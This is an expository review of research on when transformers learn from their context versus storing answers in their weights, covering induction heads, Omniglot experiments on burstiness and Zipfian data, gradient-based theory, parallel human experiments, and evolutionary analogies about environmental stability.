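# Whether predictable training data lead language models to replace in-context learning with solutions stored in their weights

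## What would it mean for stored knowledge to replace in-context learning?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Most large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer's answer can come from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed when people use the finished model, or from its context, the text it is currently processing, including the user's prompt.

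Suppose a prompt lists "Australia: Canberra" and "Kenya: Nairobi" and then ends with "Australia:". The model can copy "Canberra" from the list. This is an instance of in-context learning (ICL), in which the model uses information in the prompt to solve a task without any change to its weights. The model can also produce "Canberra" because the two words often appeared together in its training text. This is in-weights learning (IWL), in which the model relies on an association that training stored in its weights. The output alone doesn't show which one the model used. But if the list had paired Australia with Sydney, copying would produce "Sydney", while the stored association would still produce "Canberra".

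Experiments since 2022 suggest that training data influence whether a model relies on its context or its weights, and that a model which first relies on its context can later rely on its weights. A natural guess is that predictable data cause this shift, because a model doesn't need to look up an answer in its context if the answer never changes. Testing that guess requires distinguishing between several meanings of both "predictable" and "replace".

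### Attention and the two kinds of learning

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the operation that moves information between positions in the text. An attention head computes three vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at other positions, converts the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. Vaswani and colleagues write this as

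$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values for all positions, d_k is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the proportions. In a language model each position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The matrices that generate queries, keys and values belong to the weights, so they are the same for every prompt. The proportions depend on the prompt, and this is how a fixed network can treat the same final word differently after different beginnings.

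The term "in-context learning" entered the study of language models with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, or weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) found that GPT-3 could often continue a task after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. They described two nested loops. The outer loop is training, in which a procedure called gradient descent changes the weights a little after each batch of text. In the inner loop, the model picks up the task from the prompt during a single pass through the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the parameters stay frozen and only the network's internal states change as it processes the prompt, so nothing carries over to the next prompt.

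### The induction head

The best-understood mechanism for copying from context is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. For example, given the sequence A B C A, the model has to predict what follows the second A.

1. In the earlier layer, one head copies information from each position to the position after it. The vector at B now carries two facts: that this token is B, and that A came just before it.
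2. In the later layer, the induction head forms a query at the final A that matches any position whose predecessor was A. The position holding B fits, so it gets most of the attention.
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token it found there towards the output, which raises the probability of B.

The rule works whatever A and B are, including random tokens that never appeared next to each other in training, which a stored table of common word pairs could not handle. The circuit needs two layers because the induction head uses the earlier head's output. Olsson and colleagues found such heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones. They also describe a looser version that matches similar items rather than identical ones. This is the version that matters for images, where two drawings of the same character are never identical.

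Researchers dispute how much of ICL induction heads explain. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models but mostly correlational evidence for large ones. They also measured ICL as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, rather than as success on a task with worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two measures in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Success on tasks with worked examples depended mainly on other heads, called function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads hurt performance on these tasks about as little as disabling random heads. But many function-vector heads began as induction heads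 earlier in training, so the simpler circuit may help the richer one develop. Match-and-copy is a fair description of ICL in the small networks that supply most of the causal evidence on ICL and IWL.

The machinery for ICL is also learned through weight updates. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) traced the formation of induction heads during training to three interacting subcircuits, which together produce a sudden improvement in the model's predictions. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) compares training a model that can learn in context to evolution producing an organism that can adapt within its lifetime. Training can therefore write either a general procedure for reading an answer off the prompt or the answer itself into the weights, and the two compete.

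### A test bed in which both routes work

The competition between stored knowledge and in-context learning is hard to study in ordinary text, because nobody controls how often Canberra appears in a large model's training data. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) uses a more controlled setting built from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each of the 1,623 characters is a class, with 20 exemplars drawn by 20 different people. Every class gets an arbitrary whole number as its label. A prompt consists of eight exemplar-label pairs followed by another exemplar, the query, whose label the model must predict. The standard model is small, with 12 layers and vectors of length 64.

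In many training prompts, the query's class appears three times among the eight pairs. A second class also appears three times, so a model cannot succeed by naming the most common label. Such prompts are called "bursty", and this property favours ICL.

It matters that each class keeps the same label throughout training. Earlier work on learning from a few examples usually reshuffled the labels in every prompt, so the network could not rely on memorized labels and had to use the context. With fixed labels, a network can either match the query to an earlier exemplar and copy its label, or ignore the context and recall the label from its weights. Both strategies give the right answer on bursty prompts, so Chan and colleagues speak of a model's "bias" towards one or the other.

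To find out which strategy a trained model uses, researchers need prompts on which the two give different answers. A set of such prompts is called an evaluator. The table shows one short prompt under three evaluators, for a model whose training data always paired character X with 23, Y with 24, P with 7 and Q with 12.

| Prompt | Context | Query | Answer from context | Answer from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
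| Training | X 23, Y 24 | X | 23 | 23 |
| Reassigned labels | X 0, Y 1 | X | 0 | 23 |
| Query class absent | P 7, Q 12 | X | none | 23 |
| Swapped labels | X 24, Y 23 | X | 24 | 23 |

To test for ICL, researchers reassign characters to the labels 0 and 1 and compare only the model's scores for those two labels. A model that guesses will get 50 per cent, as will one that only remembers a character's training label, such as 23. Chan and colleagues normally ran this test on characters they had held out of training, so the weights contained no labels for them. Results on characters seen in training were only slightly better.

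To test for IWL, researchers leave the query's class out of the context. The model then has no matching example to copy from, and any of the training labels could be right, so with 1,600 classes a guess succeeds about once in 1,600 tries. If every training prompt contained a match for the query, a prompt without one is new to the model, and a low score may reflect the unfamiliar format as well as missing knowledge. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tried an easier version in which the correct label appears in the context, paired with the wrong character. Models did better on it, an early sign that stored knowledge can work together with labels in the prompt.

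The swapped labels show which strategy the model uses when both can produce an answer. A score of 1 means that the model always follows the context, and 0 means that it always follows the pairing from training. A score of one half could come from a model in which the two strategies are evenly matched or from an untrained one that picks between the two labels at random, so interpreting it requires the other two tests.

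The same logic carries over to other material. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) applies it to pairs of tokens in a two-layer transformer with 16 common and 64 rare tokens. Its test for ICL uses only rare tokens, so the model has to find the pair in the context; its test for IWL uses only common tokens and removes the target pair from the context. Ku and colleagues turn the swap idea into a graded score for tasks whose answers may be continuous numbers. They give the model a prompt that follows one rule after training it on another, and measure its error against each:

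$$S_{\mathrm{ICL}}=\frac{E_{\mathrm{IWL}}}{E_{\mathrm{ICL}}+E_{\mathrm{IWL}}}$$

Here E_ICL is the distance from the answer the prompt implies, and E_IWL is the distance from the answer training implies. A score near 1 means the model follows the prompt.

All of these tests classify behaviour as either ICL or IWL, but real networks don't separate the two so cleanly. Singh and colleagues warned in 2023 that ICL may depend partly on stored information, and that apparent IWL may involve some crude copying.

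### What "predictable" can mean

Training data are predictable in the most obvious sense when the same question keeps the same answer from one training prompt to the next. Ku and colleagues call this environmental stability. They distinguish it from cue reliability, which is how accurately the examples inside one prompt indicate the right answer for that prompt. In their version of the Omniglot task, each character has a label of 0 or 1. One probability determines whether the label stays the same from one training step to the next, and another determines whether the prompt shows the true label, so the experimenters can vary stability and reliability independently.

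Stable labels and accurate prompts are both forms of predictability, but they favour different strategies. If labels never change but the prompt shows the right one only 80 per cent of the time, a model that has memorised the labels is always right, while one that copies from the prompt is right 80 per cent of the time. If each label is instead set by a new coin toss at every step and the prompt is always accurate, copying is always right and memory is right half the time. Ku and colleagues found that small transformers broadly follow this pattern. When labels are perfectly stable and prompts perfectly accurate, both strategies are always right, so something other than accuracy must determine which one the model uses.

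Separately from stability, data can be predictable because they contain few tasks and repeat them often. With 100 characters instead of 1,600, each character appears 16 times as often in training, although the labels are equally fixed in both cases. A small set repeated often is easier to memorise. In Omniglot, a model can memorise each character's label. In other experiments, a task is a whole function from inputs to outputs, and task diversity is the number of distinct functions in the training data.

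Training data can be repetitive even if whole prompts rarely recur. Singh and colleagues calculated that their 1,600 characters could form about 10^27 different training prompts, far more than any model will be trained on, so the same prompt almost never appears twice. But the same pairings of character and label appear constantly. Removing duplicate documents from a training set would not reduce that kind of predictability.

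### What "replaced" can mean

In the strongest sense of replacement, a model gains the ability to learn from context and later loses it. Its accuracy with reassigned labels rises during training and then falls back towards chance. The model would need more training to relearn the ability, because the circuit would no longer exist for a prompt to activate.

In a weaker sense of replacement, the model can still learn in context but no longer relies on that ability when it also has a stored answer. Such a model still does better than chance with reassigned labels, but with swapped labels it mostly gives the answer from training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found both strategies in a two-layer network between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences. Over that period, the network's answers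 on the swap test shifted from ICL to a hybrid strategy that relies on stored labels but still needs the right label somewhere in the prompt. A user would see such a model handle an invented word well from its definition in the prompt but ignore a correction to a familiar fact.

The remaining possibility is that ICL never forms because a stored solution formed first, which "replaced" describes only loosely. In the 2025 experiments, Singh and colleagues produced this outcome deliberately by training networks first on prompts that only the hybrid could solve, then on data where copying also works. Networks that switched early still developed ICL for a while, but those that switched after the hybrid had fully formed never did. A test of the finished network cannot distinguish this outcome from ICL that appeared and was later lost, so experimenters have to save copies of the model throughout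 training and run the evaluators on each.

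## Which properties of training data make a model learn from its context?

Training with labels that change in every prompt forces a network to use its context, whereas ordinary supervised training keeps each item's label fixed and so encourages the network to memorize it. Chan and colleagues argued that text falls between these two. Words recur with roughly the same meaning, so a model benefits from storing that meaning. But a word that is rare overall, such as the name of a minor character in a novel, tends to appear many times in one document and almost nowhere else. Many words also have several meanings, and only the surrounding text shows which one applies. They hypothesized that such features explain why language models learn in context even though nobody designed their training to teach it.

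To test this, they changed the training data of their Omniglot task one property at a time and measured ICL and IWL in each model. The standard model was a 12-layer transformer with about 830,000 parameters, and each training run lasted 500,000 steps.

### Burstiness, many classes and unstable meanings

The first experiment varied the share of bursty prompts and filled the other prompts with characters drawn at random. With 1,600 classes, only about 1 in 200 random prompts contains a match for its query. As the share of bursty prompts rose, ICL improved and IWL got worse. This makes sense because copying works on bursty prompts and fails on nearly all the others. Some models that began with a bias towards ICL moved towards IWL as training went on, a shift that later studies examined.

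Burstiness alone did not produce ICL. Chan and colleagues held the share of bursty prompts at 90 per cent and raised the number of classes from 100 to 1,600. Again ICL improved and IWL declined. Each character appears less often when there are more classes, but this does not fully explain the decline in IWL, because the 1,600-class model was still much slower to memorise after the same number of exposures per class. The researchers then rotated and mirrored the characters to create 12,800 classes, which strengthened ICL further. This last step is a little less clean, because some characters look the same after a rotation, so the same image could carry more than one label.

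Chan and colleagues tested the effect of multiple labels separately. Each character had several possible labels, and the program that generated the data picked one at random for each prompt and used it throughout. A model relying on its weights could then only narrow the answer to those labels, while a matching example in the context still gave the exact answer. More labels per character led to more ICL. They reported no IWL scores for this experiment. In Ku and colleagues' later terms, this change lowers environmental stability and leaves cue reliability intact, so it comes closest to testing whether predictable answers discourage ICL.

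For the fourth result, the researchers varied how much the exemplars of one class differed, from a single fixed image, through the same image with random noise, to the full set of 20 drawings by different people. To their surprise, more variation increased ICL and decreased IWL, even though it makes the task harder for either strategy. This is plausibly because copying a label requires less generalisation than recalling one. To copy a label, the network only has to judge which of a few characters in the prompt looks most like the query, whereas to recall one it must recognise what all drawings of a character have in common, for every character in the training set.

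These experiments show that bursty data with many rare classes can produce ICL in a small transformer, but they can't show how much of the ICL in a large language model comes from such data. The small models learned only from predicting the final label in each prompt, whereas a language model learns from predicting every token. A word also gets much of its meaning from the words around it, and the Omniglot task has no equivalent. Chan and colleagues left both differences to future work, and tests on real text came later.

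### The network's design also matters

The same data did not produce ICL in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary. Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple recurrent network and with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design that retains information better. They tried 15 combinations of training settings for each design at two depths. None of the recurrent networks scored above chance on the ICL test. They were also no better than the transformer at IWL, so a stronger tendency to rely on memory doesn't explain the failure. The networks were only approximately matched in size, as the 12-layer LSTM had about 630,000 parameters, a quarter fewer than the transformer.

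This result covers one kind of data, so it doesn't establish that other designs are incapable of ICL. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) also found no effective ICL in LSTMs or simple feed-forward networks on a related task, but they note that other researchers have obtained ICL from both designs under specific conditions. Transformers seem to acquire it across a wider range of data, probably because attention gives them direct access to every earlier item.

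### A skewed distribution can support both abilities

In all the experiments above, every class was equally common, and the models could not maintain both abilities. Large language models evidently have both, since they can recall the capital of Australia and also use a word that the prompt has just defined. Chan and colleagues suspected that the difference lay in how unevenly words occur. They drew the classes from a Zipfian distribution, in which the probability of the class with frequency rank x is

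$$P(X=x)\propto\frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

An exponent α of 0 makes all classes equally likely, and larger values concentrate the data on the top-ranked classes. The table gives the results for three exponents, with 12,800 classes and 90 per cent bursty prompts. The second column follows from the formula.

| Exponent | Share of the ten most common classes | ICL on new classes | IWL on the ten most common classes | IWL on the other classes |
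|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | high | absent | chance |
| 1 | 29% | high | high | chance |
| 3 | 99.6% | lost | present but reduced | chance |

With an exponent of 1, ten classes appear often enough for the network to store their labels, while about 70 per cent of the data comes from the other 12,790. The network never memorised those rare classes, so it needed the context to label them. With an exponent of 3, the three most common classes make up 97 per cent of the data. Rare classes contribute almost nothing to the training error, and the model did not keep its ICL. IWL also fell somewhat, because the test covered ten classes and the data were concentrated on fewer.

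At an exponent of 1, the model did very well on the standard ICL test, which considers only the two labels in the prompt. Accuracy was lower, though still well above chance, when Chan and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the right label scored higher than every other label in the training set. The model often produced a label that didn't appear in the prompt. It could use both its context and its weights, but it did not reliably give the answer from the context.

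Word frequencies in many languages also follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of about 1. However, Chan and colleagues warned that the best exponent may change with the training conditions, so text may not have exactly the right skew to support both abilities. Word frequency is also an imperfect guide to how often a model trains on any particular answer, because a word appears in many different facts, whereas a class in Omniglot has one label. For example, "Canberra" is a fairly common word, but most individual facts about Canberra are rare.

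### Two solutions that form at different speeds

Chan and colleagues showed which data favour ICL without establishing why. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced their main effects in a network small enough to take apart. It has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier that turns the result into a label. Points in a 63-dimensional space replace the drawings. Each class k has a central vector μ_k, and each exemplar is a noisy version of it:

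$$\tilde{x}=\frac{\mu_k+\varepsilon\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^{2}}}$$

Here η is random noise and ε sets how much exemplars of one class differ. Reddy could therefore adjust burstiness, the number of classes, the variation within a class and the Zipf exponent separately. Increasing the first three again raised ICL and lowered IWL, and a Zipf exponent of 1 again produced both ICL and IWL.

Reddy proposes that the network learns the two solutions independently and at different speeds, until its error is close to zero. The solution that forms faster removes most of the error, which leaves little for the slower one to learn from. More classes and more variation slow memorising. Burstiness speeds up learning to copy, because each prompt contains more examples of the pairing the network has to find. With a Zipf exponent of 1, the network quickly memorises the few common classes, but the many rare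 ones keep the error high until it learns to copy. Copying then works for all classes, and memorising stops. If the exponent is much larger, there are too few rare classes to make the network learn to copy.

On this account, a larger number of classes promotes ICL only because it delays the model from storing a solution in its weights. Variation within a class causes the same delay, which explains how a harder task could produce more ICL.

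Reddy then tested whether an induction head is enough to produce these effects, using a simplified model in which only two numbers describe the attention layers, one for the strength of each of the induction head's two attention steps. With these two numbers and the classifier, the model reproduced every effect of the data seen in the full network. So the effects don't require any form of ICL more elaborate than matching and copying.

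The simulations also showed that networks learn to copy labels from the context more reliably when each prompt contains only some of the possible labels, a condition that was not on Chan and colleagues' list. Before the induction head forms, the network goes through a slow phase in which it guesses at random among the labels in the prompt. With 32 labels in total and eight in the prompt, this raises its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The guessing prepares the network for ICL by training the classifier to translate labels found in the context into answers. When Reddy used only eight labels and put all of them in every prompt, guessing from the context no longer helped, and only two of six networks learned to copy reliably. Text meets this condition, since any passage contains a tiny fraction of the vocabulary. But Reddy notes that common techniques for training large models may make the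 slow phase unnecessary, and that such models may use other mechanisms for ICL.

The small network always ended up with IWL if any of its training prompts were not bursty, because memorising can solve every prompt and copying can't. But Chan and colleagues' larger transformer still showed strong ICL at the end of training with 10 per cent non-bursty prompts and 12,800 classes. The drawings it was trained on were probably much harder to memorise than Reddy's points, which would fit the explanation based on speed.

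### How stored answers weaken the signal for copying

Reddy argues informally that one solution removes what the model would need to learn the other. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* proves part of this for a simplified transformer that learns to complete pairs of tokens. In a version with two layers and one head per layer, four numbers capture nearly everything the network learns. Three of them together form an induction head. The fourth is the strength of a stored association between each common token and its usual partner.

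Experiments on a trained network with about 50,000 parameters support this division. When the researchers removed everything except the three induction-head components, ICL accuracy was 75 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the intact network. Then removing any one of the three reduced it to 5 per cent or less. With only the stored association left, the network scored 99 per cent on the IWL test and 1 per cent on the ICL test.

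The proof concerns the gradient, the quantity that determines how much each training step changes the weights. When a network already gives the right answer with near certainty, its error is close to zero and so is the gradient. Once the stored associations are strong, the network therefore gets almost no push towards copying from any prompt that they already solve. Writing g for the average gradient that strengthens the induction head, the result is

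$$g_{\text{with stored answers}}\approx\left[f_r+(1-f_r)f_v\right]g_{\text{without stored answers}}$$

where f_r is the share of queries that are rare tokens, which the network has no chance to memorise, and f_v is the share of common queries whose correct answer differs from the usual one. The expression in brackets is simply the share of training prompts on which the stored answer fails.

Suppose that 10 per cent of queries are rare and that common tokens have an unusual partner 5 per cent of the time. The factor is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, so the induction head gets about a seventh of the training signal it would get if the network had stored nothing. If half of the queries are rare, the factor rises to 0.525. If no queries are rare and the partners never change, it falls to zero. The more often stored associations predict the right token, the weaker the training signal for learning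 to copy. This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that predictable data discourage ICL.

A second theorem covers burstiness. If the relevant pair appears b times in a long prompt, and the copies make up only a small part of it, the gradient for the induction head is about b times as large. This is because each copy gives the same evidence about where to find the answer, while the signals from the irrelevant pairs cancel out on average. In Chan and colleagues' prompts, the query's class takes up three of the eight pairs, so the gradient may not grow in proportion to b, but they also found that burstiness favours in-context learning.

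Context length also affects how quickly a model learns to copy from its context. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that in a simplified two-layer transformer, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. Doubling an already long context would therefore make it take about four times as long. Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, also found that induction heads form faster when sequences are shorter, and when the data contain more repetition. Because repetition can speed up copying as well as memorising, knowing that a dataset is repetitive isn't enough to tell which strategy it favours.

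The theorem about stored answers rests on assumptions that real text doesn't meet. It treats all common pairs as interchangeable, so the network stores them all together. It also divides tokens sharply into common ones and ones that can't be memorised, which the researchers enforced in their experiments by giving rare tokens new random vectors in every batch. In real text, frequency declines gradually, and a large model may eventually store many associations that seldom appear. The share of prompts that the model can't solve from memory would then shrink during training, even if the data stayed the same.

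A weak gradient explains why an induction head forms late or not at all, but it doesn't explain why a network would lose one that already works, which matters more for the question of replacement. In Reddy's simulations, ICL did not fade once the network had learned it. Reddy suggested that the later reports of fading might come from larger networks slowly memorising their training data.

### The same experiment with people

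Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield mainly wanted to find out whether people respond to these properties of data as models do. They tested 530 participants. On each trial, a participant saw a picture in the centre of the screen, surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, and had to choose a digit from 0 to 9. During training, the central picture also appeared in the ring, and the right answer was always the digit three steps clockwise from it. Nobody told the participants this rule. They could discover it from feedback or just memorise which digit went with which picture.

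In the first experiment, four groups of about 30 people each completed 150 training trials, with pictures drawn at Zipf exponents of 0, 1, 2 and 4. At an exponent of 0, every trial used a new picture, while at 4, one picture accounted for 139 of the 150 trials. All groups did about equally well by the end of training, but the tests without feedback showed that they had learned different things. The table gives the accuracy of the groups at exponents 0 and 4. Guessing would score 10 per cent.

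| Training data | New pictures, rule applies | Familiar pictures, no match in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0 (all different) | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Exponent 4 (highly repetitive) | 17.0% | 97.4% |

The low memory score in the first row is to be expected, because those participants had seen each picture only once. The other column shows that people who could succeed by memory mostly failed to discover the rule, even though it worked on every trial in every group. A replication with 120 new participants and preregistered predictions gave the same pattern. Small two-layer transformers trained on a similar task also scored nearly 100 per cent on new items after training on uniform data and close to chance after training on strongly skewed data.

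The effect also appeared in a task that requires more than copying a label. The researchers trained transformers to infer that A ranks above C after seeing that A ranks above B and B above C. Networks trained on varied sets of items worked out the answer from the context, while networks trained on a few frequent sets relied on memory.

These results cast doubt on the claim that a Zipf exponent of 1 lets a single model keep both abilities. At that exponent, some of Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's transformers learned to use the context and others learned to memorise, so their average looked like a single network that could do both. Across all exponents, 6.7 per cent of the networks beat chance on both tests, and even those did poorly, because they used the context only to guess among the labels in it. Larger versions with up to ten layers gave the same result. Chan and colleagues averaged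 their Zipf results over three runs, but they also describe single models that could process a prompt in both ways. The two studies differ in their images, number of labels and burstiness, so both may be right about their own set-ups. But an exponent of 1 doesn't seem to guarantee both abilities.

A different mixture worked better, with half of the queries drawn from a uniform distribution and half from a skewed one with an exponent of 2. With this mixture, 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people did well on both tests. Reddy had obtained a similar result by mixing ordinary prompts with prompts that used new classes and random labels, so that only a network with both abilities could solve all of them. In both cases, memory helped with part of the data, but a substantial part couldn't be solved from memory.

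The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw varied pictures first and repetitive ones later did better on the rule than people who had the reverse order, and they remembered the familiar pictures equally well. (The paper's methods section lists the two orders the other way round, but its results and discussion consistently attribute the benefit to early variety.) *Human Curriculum Effects Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a related parallel. People learn rule-like tasks better when they practise in blocks, and tasks without such rules better when practice is mixed. ICL shows the first advantage and IWL shows the second.

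In Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's experiment, transformers trained on varied data learned to use the context almost perfectly. When the data became repetitive, they gradually lost that ability as they memorised the frequent pairs. Reversing the order made them lose the stored answers instead. The networks were tiny and trained from scratch, and the researchers caution that scale and pretraining may change how models settle on a strategy. Still, the switch to more repetitive data caused replacement in the strong sense, because the networks lost an ability they had already learned.

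## Does a more stable task make a model stop using its context?

Chan and colleagues found more ICL when each character had several possible labels, which suggests that models use their context when stored answers are unreliable. Their experiment did not show how stable an answer has to be before a model relies on its weights instead. Ku and colleagues varied stability directly. They took their predictions from evolutionary biology, where researchers study a similar question about when genes fix a trait and when the trait depends on an organism's environment.

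### The prediction from evolutionary biology

Phenotypic plasticity is the ability of one set of genes to produce different traits in different conditions. Water fleas, for example, grow protective helmets and spines only when they detect chemicals from predators. Other traits develop in much the same way whatever the conditions. Some songbirds develop their song even if they grow up without hearing other birds.

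According to *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, natural selection favours plasticity when an organism's surroundings are highly uncertain and the organism also gets informative cues about them. Otherwise selection favours a fixed trait. A water flea in a pond that always contains predators could grow its helmet every time, and a flea that couldn't detect predators would gain nothing from being able to switch. Ku and colleagues trace this reasoning to work that Stearns and Stephens published separately in 1989.

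*On the Evolution of Learning* summarises a 1991 argument by Stephens that learning is most useful when conditions change between generations but stay regular within one. If conditions never change, inborn behaviour is good enough. If they change so erratically that the past doesn't help predict the future, there is nothing to learn. If learning has any disadvantage, it shouldn't evolve in either case.

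If we treat training as evolution and a single prompt as a lifetime, the theory predicts in-weights learning (IWL) when the right answer stays the same across prompts, and in-context learning (ICL) when the answer varies between prompts but each prompt reliably shows it.

Ku and colleagues also suggest a biological parallel for models that move from ICL to IWL during training. In 1953 Conrad Waddington described fruit flies that developed wings without the usual crossveins after a heat shock. After generations of selection for this trait, flies developed it without the heat shock. Biologists use the term genetic assimilation when a response that once needed an environmental cue becomes fixed in the genes.

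Later work broadly supports the prediction, with some complications. In simulations, *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (2024) found that evolved networks gained most from learning when their environment changed often or by a large amount. In a fruit-fly experiment, *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* (2025) found that predictability affected which traits evolved, not just how plastic they were. Predictable fluctuations favoured better survival at high temperatures, while unpredictable ones favoured changes in reproduction.

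### Networks that learn not to learn

Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020), in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, drew a similar comparison between evolution and meta-learning, in which a slow outer process trains a network on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. In the versions closest to ICL, the network adapts without changing its weights further. Researchers usually want such networks to adapt, but Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, asked when a network would do better not to adapt.

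Lange and Sprekeler's simplest task is a game with two slot-machine arms. One arm always pays 0. The other pays a noisy amount around an average μ, which is fixed during a game. Each new game draws μ from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p, so this arm is usually the worse one. σ_l sets how much individual payments vary, and therefore how many pulls a player needs to estimate μ. Each game lasts T pulls, which they call the agent's lifetime.

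A good player tries the uncertain arm n times and then stays with whichever arm looks better. The best n is the one that maximises

$$-n+\mathbb{E}\left[(T-n)\,\mu\,p(\hat{\mu}>0)\right]$$

where μ̂ is the player's estimate of μ after the n trial pulls. The first term is the cost of exploring, since each trial pull loses 1 on average. The second is the expected gain from playing the uncertain arm for the rest of the game if it looks good.

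Whether exploring is worthwhile depends heavily on σ_p, according to a rough calculation that is not in the paper. In a game of 100 pulls with σ_p at 0.5, the uncertain arm is the better one in 2 per cent of games, and even a player who knew μ in advance would gain only 0.42 per game on average. One trial pull loses 1 on average, so exploring isn't worthwhile. If σ_p is 2, the uncertain arm is better in 31 per cent of games and knowing μ adds about 40 per game, so a few trial pulls are worthwhile unless the payments are very noisy. With 1,000 pulls per game, exploring could be worthwhile even when σ_p is 0.5.

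Lange and Sprekeler used reinforcement learning to train small LSTMs on this game, with many combinations of σ_p and σ_l. These LSTMs learned in context under the conditions where the theory favours exploring, although LSTMs had failed to do so on Chan and colleagues' Omniglot data. Under other conditions they always chose the safe arm, even in games where the uncertain arm was better. This happened either because the tasks were so alike that the safe arm was nearly always best, or because the payments were so noisy that the network couldn't learn enough in the time it had. Longer games made exploring worthwhile over a wider range of conditions.

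The boundary between the two strategies was sharp. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different random starting points under conditions near the boundary, where the theory slightly favours exploring. Some networks never tried the uncertain arm, while the others explored. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy. Averaging over networks trained under identical conditions can therefore hide two opposite strategies. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's transformers split similarly at a Zipf exponent of 1.

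The effect of lifetime also appeared in a more complicated task. Agents moved around a six-by-six grid containing a small reward in a fixed place, a medium reward that moved between episodes, and a large reward that was further away and could be in even more places. Agents with short lifetimes walked straight to the small reward every time. As lifetimes grew, agents began to search for the medium reward and then for the large one. Agents did worse when Lange and Sprekeler tested them with a different lifetime from the one in training, because each agent had learned a strategy suited to its training lifetime.

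These results suggest that a network may hard-code an answer both when the answer never changes and when it varies a great deal but the examples are too few or too noisy to reveal it. For a transformer, the equivalent of a short lifetime would be a prompt with too few examples.

The games also differ from a changing environment in that each game's μ is drawn independently, so remembering the previous game is never useful. The parameter σ_p controls how similar the tasks are, not how long each one lasts. Lange and Sprekeler suspected that the persistence of conditions in a changing environment would play a similar role to lifetime, but they didn't test it.

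### Varying stability and reliability separately

Ku and colleagues tested persistence with transformers that had four layers and vectors of length 128. Each training step used a batch of 128 prompts that all shared the same underlying rule, which could change before the next step.

In their Omniglot task, each prompt contains two characters labelled 0 or 1 and a query that belongs to the same class as one of them. Before each step, each of the 1,623 characters keeps its label with probability γ and otherwise switches to the other label. The researchers measure stability by the correlation between a character's labels at successive steps, which is α = 2γ − 1. (This α is unrelated to the Zipf exponent.) At α = 0, every label is chosen at random at each step, and at α = 1, labels never change.

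Each label in the prompt is correct with probability ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 the prompt carries no information about the answer. But the training target is always the query's true label, so the network can still learn the task in its weights when the prompts are misleading.

The second task is to predict a point on a wave, A sin(x + φ), from ten example points. Adding random noise to the examples makes them less reliable. The amplitude A and phase φ drift from step to step according to

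$$\theta_t=\alpha\,\theta_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

where θ stands for the pair (A, φ) and θ_new is a fresh random draw, with A between 0.5 and 1.5 and φ between 0 and 2π. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), because each state depends on the one just before it. As in the Omniglot task, α = 0 gives a new rule at every step and α = 1 gives a rule that never changes.

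For each task, Ku and colleagues combined 11 levels of stability with 12 levels of reliability. They added nine settings that varied the number of characters and ran every setting three times, for a total of 819 runs of 50,000 steps each. They tested each model on clean prompts that followed a new rule and calculated its ICL preference score, which is near 1 when the model follows the prompt.

### Context wins until the task hardly changes

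In the wave task, the ICL score fell as stability rose, most steeply near α = 1. Cleaner examples raised the score, mainly at low and moderate stability. Once the wave was almost completely stable, models relied on their weights regardless of how clean the examples were.

The drop was more abrupt on Omniglot. Up to a stability (α) of about 0.95, the score depended mainly on how reliable the prompts were, and stability made little difference. The score then fell sharply as α approached 1, except when prompts were always correct (ρ = 1). In that case, models could keep a strong preference for their context even though the labels never changed.

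These results match the biological prediction that stability favours IWL. One subheading in the conference version of the paper mistakenly reverses this, with stable environments favouring ICL, but the paper's text and data contradict that subheading. Ku and colleagues give the heading as "Stable environments favor IWL" in the conference slides.

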